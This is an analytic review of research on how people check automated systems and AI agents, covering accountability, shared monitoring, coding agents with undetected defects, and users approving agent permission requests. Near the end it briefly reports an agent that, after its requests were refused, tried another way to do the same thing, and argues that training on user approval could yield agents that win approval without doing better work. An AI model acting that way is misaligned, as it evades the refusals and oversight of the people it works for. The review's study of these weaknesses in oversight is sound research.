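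Physicians in a control group, who received no statement about responsibility, got 59.2% of the final diagnoses right. Those who read that they bore full responsibility did about the same, at 59.6%, while those who read that responsibility was shared equally scored 49.6%. In the remaining group, a reminder of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed, and accuracy was 71.7%.

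The result for full responsibility resembles the one for pilots. Doctors already assume that they answer for a diagnosis, so telling them so may add nothing. The result for shared responsibility is more relevant to what happens when people lose some of their responsibility, and it is in the direction we would expect from diffusion of responsibility. Physicians in the shared-responsibility group also judged their own accuracy less well, with an average gap between confidence and correctness of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.15 in the control group.

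The evidence for the drop in accuracy is weak, however. The drop was not statistically significant compared with the control group (p = .07) and was barely significant compared with the physicians with full responsibility (p = .047). A p-value of .047 means that a difference at least that large would occur about one time in twenty if the statements had no effect, and Liu and Wu made six such comparisons of accuracy.

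The evidence that the reminder improved diagnoses is stronger, but the improvement may not have come from better checking. Physicians who saw the reminder agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, so they may have done better by accepting good advice that others rejected rather than by catching the AI's mistakes. But the physicians with shared responsibility also changed their diagnoses more often, and they scored lowest, so frequent revision alone cannot explain the gain. Perhaps the reminder helped people tell good advice from bad. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt, and they say diffusion of responsibility is only a possible explanation for their results.

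The physicians also had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, and when the AI agreed with a wrong diagnosis, the programme moved on to the next case. Someone who reviews compliance alerts usually sees the software's opinion first and may never open the evidence. Liu and Wu's experiment therefore shows how people settle a disagreement with a machine after forming their own view, but not whether responsibility would make them form one.

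### When the machine is easier to defend

Some people who expect to be questioned about their decisions examine the evidence more carefully. Others, like the Canadian judges and lawyers who used software they doubted, look for the decision that will be easiest to defend, which may be the one the machine recommends.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, tested reliance on advice under different degrees of scrutiny. They asked 410 people recruited online to estimate the value of a house, which the participants were to imagine was theirs. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. Others were going to report it on an application for a business loan, where a lender would review it. After their first estimate, participants received a valuation 6% lower, either from an estate agent or from an algorithm, and then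 gave a final figure. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the distance to the advice that a person moved:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

People relied more on the algorithm when they expected somebody to review the result. Those who were deciding whether to sell gave its advice an average weight of 0.53, while those who expected a review because they would have to report the value gave it 0.72. A weight of 0 means keeping the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means adopting the algorithm's advice. If a person first estimated $300,000, the advice would be $282,000. A weight of 0.53 would then lower the estimate to about $290,500, and a weight of 0.72 would lower it to about $287,000.

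The experiment tested judgment and contained no planted error, so greater reliance was not necessarily a mistake. Loan applicants also have an obvious motive to overstate what their house is worth, so accepting a lower valuation may have been a sensible correction or a way to look honest. The scrutiny was also not very strong. On a seven-point scale of concern about justifying the use of the advice, the people applying for a loan averaged 3.82 and the people thinking of selling averaged 3.44.

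Aghazadeh and colleagues ran a follow-up with 101 people to examine the motive. Participants had to report a value on a loan application and could choose a human or an algorithm as their adviser. When told to be accurate, 37% chose the algorithm, compared with 54% when told to be objective. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. But participants generally considered humans more prone to bias and algorithms slightly more prone to error, which suggests that a person worried about looking biased might prefer an adviser that makes more mistakes.

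People who expect scrutiny do not always favour the machine. Aghazadeh and colleagues note that earlier studies of financial reporting and auditing generally found people giving an algorithm's advice less weight than a human's, especially when the risk of an inspection was high. In their own experiment, telling participants that 90% of the adviser's valuations were accurate raised the weight that loan applicants gave to the estate agent from 0.58 to 0.79, but left the weight they gave to the algorithm roughly unchanged. Across these studies, people may be leaning towards whatever they think the reviewer will accept, as Tetlock's participants did when they knew the politics of the person they would be talking to.

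Doctors have some reason to think that reviewers will accept the machine's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia and colleagues put an imaginary malpractice case to 2,000 US adults, who judged a doctor less liable for harm if the doctor had accepted an AI system's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the study in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

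The case involved a patient with ovarian cancer who suffered harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received separates the effect of the AI's recommendation from the effect of the treatment.

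| Dose given | AI's recommendation | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For the same dose and harm, every group rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had recommended what the doctor did. Four of the six differences are statistically significant. The AI's recommendation raised ratings by about 0.4 points for either dose among Americans, and by nearly 0.8 points among German physicians when the dose was unusual.

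This does not give doctors a reason to follow every recommendation the machine makes. When the AI advised an unusual dose, a doctor who accepted it gained the machine's support but lost the protection of standard practice, and Tacconelli and colleagues found little difference between accepting the advice and rejecting it. The pressure to defer was clear only when the machine recommended the usual treatment, and in most such cases deferring is probably right. The pressure becomes dangerous when the usual treatment is wrong for an exceptional patient, which is when a hospital most needs an independent human check.

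Both studies measured how people judge a doctor, not how doctors behave. Jurors' views may not affect what doctors do, because doctors may not know those views or may care more about the patient. But the ratings show why holding people liable for bad outcomes could fail to make them check a machine. If agreeing with the machine is a defence, a person can reduce the risk of blame without looking at the evidence.

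### Accountability for an hour and accountability for years

Most of these experiments add accountability for people who have little at stake, by telling some of them that they will have to explain themselves in an interview. Workers who lose accountability have usually had it for some time before a manager stops asking questions or a regulator stops visiting. If students check more when they expect to explain themselves, it is reasonable to guess that workers check less when they no longer expect to, but habits could make the change slower or smaller than the experiments imply. The change could also be larger, if workers take the end of questioning as a sign that the work never mattered.

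The researcher's presence may also matter. Wilkins found only two earlier experiments on accountability in the use of automation, the student study of 2000 and the one by Shah and Bliss, and observed that in such research the experimenter was in the room as an authority figure. At work, a compliance manager seldom watches the reviewer in person. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data.

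The groups differed in how many resources they shared with the partner and in both players' scores. Wilkins measured accountability by how prepared participants felt to justify their decisions, and the groups did not differ significantly on this measure or on any of six workload ratings. The results are some evidence that people behave differently when they expect an interview with someone who is not there. They don't show that people check the machine more, because the game involved working with a machine rather than looking for its mistakes.

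Wilkins also pointed out that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts. The flights in Skitka's comparison lasted about 67 minutes in total, and the aid failed twelve times, or once every five or six minutes. A reviewer of alerts may go for weeks without seeing the software make a serious mistake. Accountability that keeps a student alert for an hour, with frequent failures as a reminder, may wear off over months in which every check finds no error.

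A more direct test would take place at work. An employer could stop examining the decisions of randomly chosen reviewers for several months, keep examining their colleagues' decisions, and plant known errors in everyone's cases to see who finds them. The reviewers would have to know which group they were in, because the experiment would change whether they expect to be questioned about their decisions. A firm that checks invoices or expense claims could do this at little risk, but a hospital could hardly justify it with real patients.

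## Experiments in which checking is shared with another person or a machine

An employer can also weaken a person's responsibility by giving the same job to two people. A manager can still question either of them, but neither is solely responsible. Researchers can set this up in a laboratory while keeping the machine and the workload the same. Experiments on shared checking can therefore isolate one part of the claim, that diluting responsibility makes people check less even when everyone remains accountable.

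People seem to watch less carefully in groups even without automation. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

### Two people watching one machine

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin ran a series of experiments in which people monitored automation while doing other tasks. In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues led some participants to believe that a crewmate was checking the same automated system. They checked it less often than participants who worked alone and were more likely to miss its failures. But the study did not compare a pair's combined performance with one person's, and the participants who worked alone checked so thoroughly that a pair could hardly have done better.

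In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) made the missing comparison in a simulated control room for a chemical plant, using 36 participants, nearly all students. Each participant ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, and exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. They also monitored a system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and announced its planned response. To check a diagnosis fully, participants had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and another soon followed.

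Half the participants did all three tasks alone. The others sat in pairs, separated by a partition, and shared only the monitoring. The researchers told the pairs that only the team's performance would count. The system made 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes, all correct, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many failures they missed.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. The gap grew during the session, because people working alone gradually checked a little more and those with a partner a little less.

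Each pair checked 125 different diagnoses on average. This was not significantly more than the 112 that one person checked (p = .18), but with only nine pairs the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The two partners made 169 checks between them, about 50% more than one person, but covered only 11% more diagnoses.

Some of the drop may have been a sensible attempt to avoid duplicate work. Two colleagues who could talk might agree to check alternate diagnoses, so that each did half the work and they missed nothing. The researchers had forbidden talking, so participants had to guess what their partner was doing.

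Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two further experiments to test whether having a partner is enough to make people monitor automation less well. Some people with a partner again believed that only the team's performance would count, while others expected feedback on their own performance. Those who expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their pairs did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found a similar number of failures, and their pairs did better than one person.

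Everyone in both groups had a partner, which made their checks equally redundant, so redundancy alone cannot have caused the loss. The groups differed in whether individuals expected feedback on how they had done. This is the best evidence in the Berlin series that people check automation less when nobody will evaluate them personally. However, the partner was human, and feedback after an experiment is a mild form of accountability.

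### Why two people may do no better than one

Engineers often install two of a component because two independent ones seldom fail together. If each fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. The same arithmetic applies to two people if each finds a share *q* of the failures and their misses are independent:

share found by the pair = 1 − (1 − q)²

However, people may be less watchful when they know someone else is also checking. The following figures apply if each person finds 25% fewer failures than they would alone, as in Cymek's experiments.

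| One person alone finds | Pair finds, with no loss of effort | Pair finds, if each finds 25% fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 70% |
| 80% | 96% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 92% |

If one person would find nine in ten failures alone, a drop of a quarter in each person's detection rate is just enough to cancel the benefit of adding a second. If one person would find only six in ten, the pair still does better despite the same drop. A second checker is therefore most likely to add nothing when the first is already good. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Sagan (2004), writing about nuclear security, in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, a crew of two or three does better than one person, but a large enough crew does worse.

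This arithmetic reconciles experiments that show a loss from working in pairs with others that show no benefit. The loss is in how well each person checks, while the lack of benefit is in what the pair finds together. Both occurred in the same experiment in 2018.

An earlier experiment with flight crews also found no benefit, but loafing may not have been the reason. Skitka described it in her report to NASA, and Skitka and colleagues (2000) published it as *Automation bias and errors*. Forty-eight students flew a simulated aircraft alone, and 96 flew in crews of two. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, as in Skitka's comparison of flights with and without an aid.

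Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and two-person crews did no better than one-person crews. If one person misses that many, two equally watchful people whose misses were independent would both miss only about 0.6 events. Comparing 48 one-person crews with 48 two-person crews would very probably have revealed a benefit that large.

The co-pilots helped monitor the instruments, but they could not watch all the time because they also had to work through 75 multiplication problems. The pilots steered and pressed all the buttons. Skitka did not record how closely each person watched. The pilots may have relaxed because they had a co-pilot, or the co-pilots may have been too busy multiplying to help. A parallel NASA experiment with professional pilots could not settle the question, because none of them flew alone.

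Skitka also tried three kinds of training. Some crews were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. The rest were also told that they must, and learned that people tend to rely too heavily on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
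|---|---|
| Crews could verify | 3.84 |
| Crews must verify | 3.31 |
| Crews must verify and learned about the errors | 2.59 |

Only the lessons about the errors made a significant difference. The order to verify did not significantly reduce commission errors on its own, and the word on the screen had no effect. As in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, telling people about likely errors did more than telling them they had a duty to check.

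The lessons did not reduce omission errors. A wrong instruction gives people an occasion to check, but to catch an unannounced event they have to watch the instruments constantly. Similar lessons might help compliance staff question the alerts they receive, but would probably do less to help them catch breaches that raise no alert.

### Checking after somebody else

The Berlin pairs watched the same system at the same time, but in many workplaces people check one after another. Cymek and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in sequence. The second person could see the first person's results, which were almost free of errors. Those who went second checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone. Both social loafing and Dell'Acqua's model would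 predict this, since a colleague's excellent record makes another check seem unlikely to find anything.

Hospitals use double checks to prevent medication errors. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of these, the rules required a second nurse to check. The second nurse checked independently in only 1% of these cases. In 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as a calculated dose.

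Where the rules required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 21% higher). Where a double check was optional, nurses asked for one in about a quarter of cases, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. This may be because nurses ask when they have a doubt, which gives the colleague something definite to look for. The nurses who ask may also be more careful in general, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

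Diffusion of responsibility may be one reason why compulsory checks do so little. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention it in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, but the 14 studies they reviewed point to many others, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Some nurses also thought the risk was low. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* quotes a nurse who saw no need to repeat the whole check on an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

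A person who reads a software alert before looking at the evidence is also making a primed check. The hospital results give some reason to doubt that a required human review adds much after an alert, although they come from people checking each other's work.

### Following a robot

Cymek and colleagues used a machine as the first checker. They asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults, which took about 90 minutes. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board people looked at and how long they took.

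Twenty of the students saw boards on which the researchers had marked defects in red. An industrial robot arm called Panda appeared to have inspected the boards first and found these defects, but it had inspected nothing. The other 22 students saw no marks and believed that Panda was inspecting different boards. The images came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The marks were perfect in the first three blocks but left out five defects in the last.

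People working alone found 4.23 of these five defects on average, while those following the robot found 3.30. But the people following the robot did not visibly put in less effort. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image at the start to about 11 at the end. They also gave similar answers when asked how much effort they had made and whether they had felt responsible for the task.

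Even with this loss, the robot was well worth having. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if its partners left those marks in place, they and the robot together found about 94, compared with about 77 for people working alone. But the partners were supposed to catch the five defects the robot missed, and they overlooked about 1.7 of them. They would have overlooked 0.8 if they had been as good at finding those five as people working alone.

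The evidence for the loss is not very strong. The p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .07. The students had also signed up for either a "human–robot collaboration" study or a "visual inspection" study, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Lack of practice may also have contributed. By the last block, people working alone had found dozens of defects themselves, while the robot's partners had never needed to find one, because every defect in 240 consecutive images had been marked. They also had good reason to expect no unmarked defects. The result may therefore reflect the robot's reliability and the partners' lack of practice as much as shared responsibility.

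In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people put cotton balls into gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot. They filled about as many bags, with about as many mistakes, in each case. Those working with a robot tended to report the least effort. However, people packing bags can see at once whether the work is getting done, so they may have less room to slacken than people searching for rare defects.

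### Looking without seeing

The people who worked with the robot apparently moved the square across the boards as thoroughly as the other participants but took in less of what they uncovered. Cymek and colleagues suggest that this was *inattentive processing*, in which a person looks at information without consciously taking it in. For example, a commuter who glances at the departure board every morning might one day fail to notice that the usual train is missing.

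Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012 that people working with an automated assistant opened all the information they needed to detect an error, but failed to detect it and did not know what the information had been. Similarly, Sarter and colleagues found in 2007 that most pilots in their study looked at the display showing the automation's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

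Poor checking is hard to detect from records of what people do when they look at the material without paying attention to it. Centeno's logs at Canaccord showed that he wasn't checking properly, because nobody can review hundreds of trades in a few seconds. Similar records would not have revealed a problem with the robot's partners, who looked at nearly everything and took as long as people working alone. The researchers could detect the poorer checking only because they knew where the defects were. Studies that count clicks, pages opened or minutes spent, as Kupfer and colleagues did, could miss it.

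Lapses in attention may also limit what accountability can achieve. People who expect questions can decide to open every file, but they may not be able to decide to stay alert to a fault they have never seen. Individual feedback in Cymek's 2018 experiments increased both the number of checks and the detection of failures. But people in the Berlin task could check by opening particular readings and comparing them with the diagnosis, whereas searching hundreds of similar images for a small crack depends more on attention. The explanation is still tentative, because Cymek and colleagues inferred the lapse in attention from the missed defects and did not measure mental effort directly.

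### Feeling responsible and expecting questions

In the robot experiment, people missed more but did not report feeling less responsible. This counts against the simple explanation that people miss more with a partner because they feel less responsible and so make less effort. In the 2016 control-room experiment, people with a partner checked less and knew that they were not solely responsible for the monitoring, but they reported feeling about as liable and as motivated as people working alone.

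The questionnaires may have been too crude to detect a change. The robot study asked only one question about responsibility, at the end of the session, and few people would admit to a researcher that they had not felt responsible for their task. *Losing Control in Social Situations* reports that players of a game felt less in control of the outcome when another player was present, however many points they had lost. The researchers propose that this feeling arises while people plan and carry out an action. If so, a question at the end of a session might not detect it. However, the game study measured feelings of control, which are not quite the same as feelings of responsibility.

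People may even accept more of the blame when they work with a machine than when they work with a colleague. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to imagine that they had assessed bank loans with a partner and that the team had discriminated against applicants. It was unclear who had caused the harm. On a 0-to-100 scale, people with an AI partner rated their own responsibility at 47.81 on average, and those with a human partner at 40.81. In three further studies, people also assigned 9 to 14 points more responsibility to the human member of a team when the partner was an AI, apparently because they saw the AI as less free to choose what it did.

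These were imaginary cases in which the harm had already happened, so they show how people assign blame, not how carefully they check. None of them involved a person working alone, so people might accept more responsibility when working with a machine than with a colleague, but still feel less responsible than if they had done the whole job themselves.

Accountability can change without changing how responsible people feel. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people's checking changed when they were led to expect something different after the session. The experiments on sharing therefore support the idea that people check less when nobody will examine their own work more than the idea that they stop feeling responsible. A compliance reviewer could feel fully responsible for his alerts and still check them less carefully than he would if his manager were going to look at some of them.

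## Experiments with people who supervise AI tools

Most of the older experiments used aids that announced a gauge reading or marked a scratch. Current AI tools do much more of the work. An *AI agent*, for example, carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, while its user approves the steps or reviews the finished work. People still miss many of the errors these tools make, and they seem to check more carefully when they have a reason to expect one.

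The main experiments varied how accurate the tool was, how visible its errors were, or how it asked for permission. None varied whether people would have to answer for the result, so the experiments can support the claim that people become complacent, but not that losing responsibility is the cause.

### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

Dell'Acqua tested his model of a recruiter on 181 professionals, whom he hired for an hour each through an online platform. Each read 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested numeracy, so he knew the right answers.

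Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters either no tool or one that was right nearly always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. He told those with a tool how accurate it was. The first twelve applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The results below cover the other 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The accuracy score includes recruiters' confidence, and runs from 1 for someone who is certain and wrong to 10 for someone who is certain and right. The figure for each tool is the average for recruiters without a tool plus Dell'Acqua's estimate of that tool's effect.

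| Tool | Correct decisions | Accuracy score | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| About 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| About 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Nearly perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the worse of the two imperfect tools spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the better one, which was the clearest difference between the two groups. They also had a higher accuracy score, but that difference was only borderline significant (p = .05 or .06, depending on the analysis). The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = .52), and so could the difference in clicks.

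The recruiters with the better tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters who had no tool, although Dell'Acqua describes them as "falling asleep at the wheel". The worse tool may instead have made people more attentive. The recruiters with the 85% tool could have got about 85% of their decisions right by copying it, but they got 74%. They must have overruled it often, and wrongly more often than rightly. Even people who had read that their tool was right more than 99% of the time lost about 15 points by overruling it. Overruling a tool too often is not automation bias, although these recruiters may still have looked too briefly to improve on its advice.

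According to Dell'Acqua, the worse tool mainly helped the 72% of recruiters who said they had considerable experience in hiring. It raised their accuracy score by 0.29 points, compared with 0.12 for the less experienced. The nearly perfect tool helped the experienced recruiters less (0.72 points against 0.86), perhaps because they were readier to overrule it. A person plausibly needs some expertise to add anything to a mediocre tool. But only 49 of the recruiters in the analysis were less experienced, about twelve for each tool, and both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

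All recruiters could earn the same bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, so the stakes stayed the same while the quality of the tool varied. At the end, the recruiters rated how personally responsible they had felt for their decisions. Dell'Acqua does not report their answers, which might have shown whether a better tool makes people feel less responsible.

### Programmers and defects that pass the tests

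In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what makes people look closely at an AI tool's work. They used the fact that faulty software often crashes or fails a test, whereas a recruiter who wrongly rejects an applicant gets no warning. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming six short tasks to complete with a coding agent.

The tasks came in two rounds of three. Each round had one task where the agent's code was correct, one where an error made the supplied tests fail, and one where the code contained a "silent defect", the researchers' term for an error that the tests did not detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it.

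In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not necessarily reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen it, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on these tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect.

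Very few participants accepted the code based on the passing tests alone. Most made at least one further check, but these checks often could not reveal the defect.

| What participants did with a silent defect | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the supplied tests | 33 | 32 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
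| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

The number of checks did not differ between the rounds. In the first round, participants more often reran an old example or asked the agent to "check" its own work. In the second, more of them tested the requirement that the agent had got wrong, and they understood the result better.

Between the rounds, the researchers had shown participants how their first three solutions had turned out. One participant said that failing a task that had seemed to go well "made me think there might be a trap". That fits the hiring experiment in which a warning about errors, but not a paragraph about responsibility, increased checking. But seeing one's results is also a mild form of evaluation, like the individual feedback that restored checking in Cymek's experiments. Everyone saw their results, so the study doesn't show whether participants improved because they had learned that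 the agent made mistakes, because somebody was examining their work, or just because they had practised.

Lack of skill also explains some of the failures. People who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. The advanced and beginner groups were small, with only seven and six people. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realize what the result meant. Accountability might have made those participants run more tests, but it would not have taught them to interpret the results.

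Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure (50%), but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. This is the study's most striking result, and it may mean that a single success is enough to make people stop looking. It is also the least secure result, because the 11 tasks came from only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The gap between 50% and 9.1% remained significant after an adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

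Another result gives reason to doubt the 9.1%. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure had made them more alert only temporarily, their rate should have returned to roughly 39%, but 9.1% is about a quarter of that. The counts may also be slightly off. The paper's overall rate of 40% for the 35 silent defects after a visible failure implies 14 fixes, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles.

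One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that a serious task would have received more checking. The researchers did not vary the stakes or tell some participants that they would have to defend their code, so we can't say how much difference either would have made.

### Reliance that builds up

The agent in this study produced faulty code in four of six tasks, which would put most people off using it. Users of a good tool may see only correct answers for weeks before it makes a serious mistake.

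Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, summarizes his own research on people who supervise AI tools. Over time, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think a problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A tool can therefore look successful in its first months because it saves time, while its users become less able to catch its mistakes.

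The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it offers little help in judging how much an employer should worry. The link between reliance and missed errors may also partly reflect differences among people, since trusting people would rely on the system early and believe it later. The research compared kinds of assistance and did not test whether people's level of accountability made a difference.

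Spatola argues that tight deadlines and productivity targets in organizations can make it reasonable for an employee to accept the system's answer. This bears on accountability because accepting the answer was similarly reasonable for the checker in the earlier illustration, who bore only part of the harm from an error.

### How people respond to an agent's requests

Records from commercial coding agents cover far more people than any laboratory study, but it is hard to tell from them how closely anyone was watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over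 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but had switched from approving every step to stepping in when something went wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

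That may well be true of many users, but people who no longer approve each step also have more occasions to interrupt. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. An experiment would have to show experienced users a dangerous action to find out whether they would notice it.

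Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only the other 3% deserved refusal. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, rather than ordinary users, for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

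Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were just as accountable throughout, so habit, boredom or growing trust is a better explanation for the decline than reduced accountability. Some of the decline may be due to differences among testers, if those who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers knew that the company was evaluating them, but not what it was looking for, and knowing this did not make most of them read the command. They may have assumed that the evaluation concerned their code or speed. If so, they had no more reason to read the requests than Centeno had to read his trades while his supervisors were asking for paperwork. They were also working in an environment set up for the study, where a deleted file would not have harmed them.

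An automated checker that the company offers in place of these requests blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed. If their misses had been independent of the checker's, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, people who saw only the commands the checker had allowed might read each one more carefully. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. It did not say how many harmless commands the testers or the checker would have blocked.

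People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants who decided on an agent's requests themselves approved 40.3% of those that went too far. Each participant saw seven such requests, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. The aid used by Skitka's students also failed often, every few minutes. The experiments differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that tests with frequent errors may make human oversight look better than it would be in ordinary work.

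Another group in this experiment wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do. Among the first 94 participants in the analysis, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case. The group with rules had only 16 members, so the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 10 to 40 points). Participants approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that their rules referred to them. Because the rules had already filtered which requests they saw, this rate does not show that writing rules makes people careless.

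Many users of coding agents hand over their decisions in a similar way. According to Anthropic, a quarter of Claude Code sessions with the user present start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and people's files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request had not made clear what the action would do to the files, with some cases involving both. The paper's figures come from reports of trouble, so they don't measure how often an approval leads to harm.

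People may keep approving an agent's requests without trusting it more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests habit, fatigue and the need to keep working as other explanations. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another way of doing the same thing. People have less reason to read an agent's requests if refusing them doesn't stop it.

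### Whose problem a mistake would be

Someone who uses a coding agent on a personal project bears most of the harm if it deletes the files, so lost responsibility can hardly explain why that person would approve its requests without checking them. It could explain more about an employee whose colleagues will have to repair the damage, and still more about a paid tester. Showing all three groups the same dangerous command would help test this, but the test with 1,053 people included only paid testers.

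In the usage records, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Responsibility is roughly constant in this comparison, since the same kinds of users are answerable for the same projects. Some users probably reject plans because they have changed their minds about what they want, rather than because they caught an error. Still, plans are easier to understand than lines of code, and there are far fewer of them, so people may examine what seems worth the effort, however responsible they are.

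In the earlier experiments that varied accountability, such as Liu and Wu's with physicians, no participants had to approve a long series of an agent's actions.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", for reasons that do not depend on lost responsibility. Users have to pursue a goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and text faster than anyone can read them. They therefore fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes the tests. They also gradually lose the skill to judge the work, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators.

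They add that the damage could spread to the agent. Developers often train AI models on signals of user approval. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could produce agents that are better at getting approval but no better at the work, which would make careful oversight harder.

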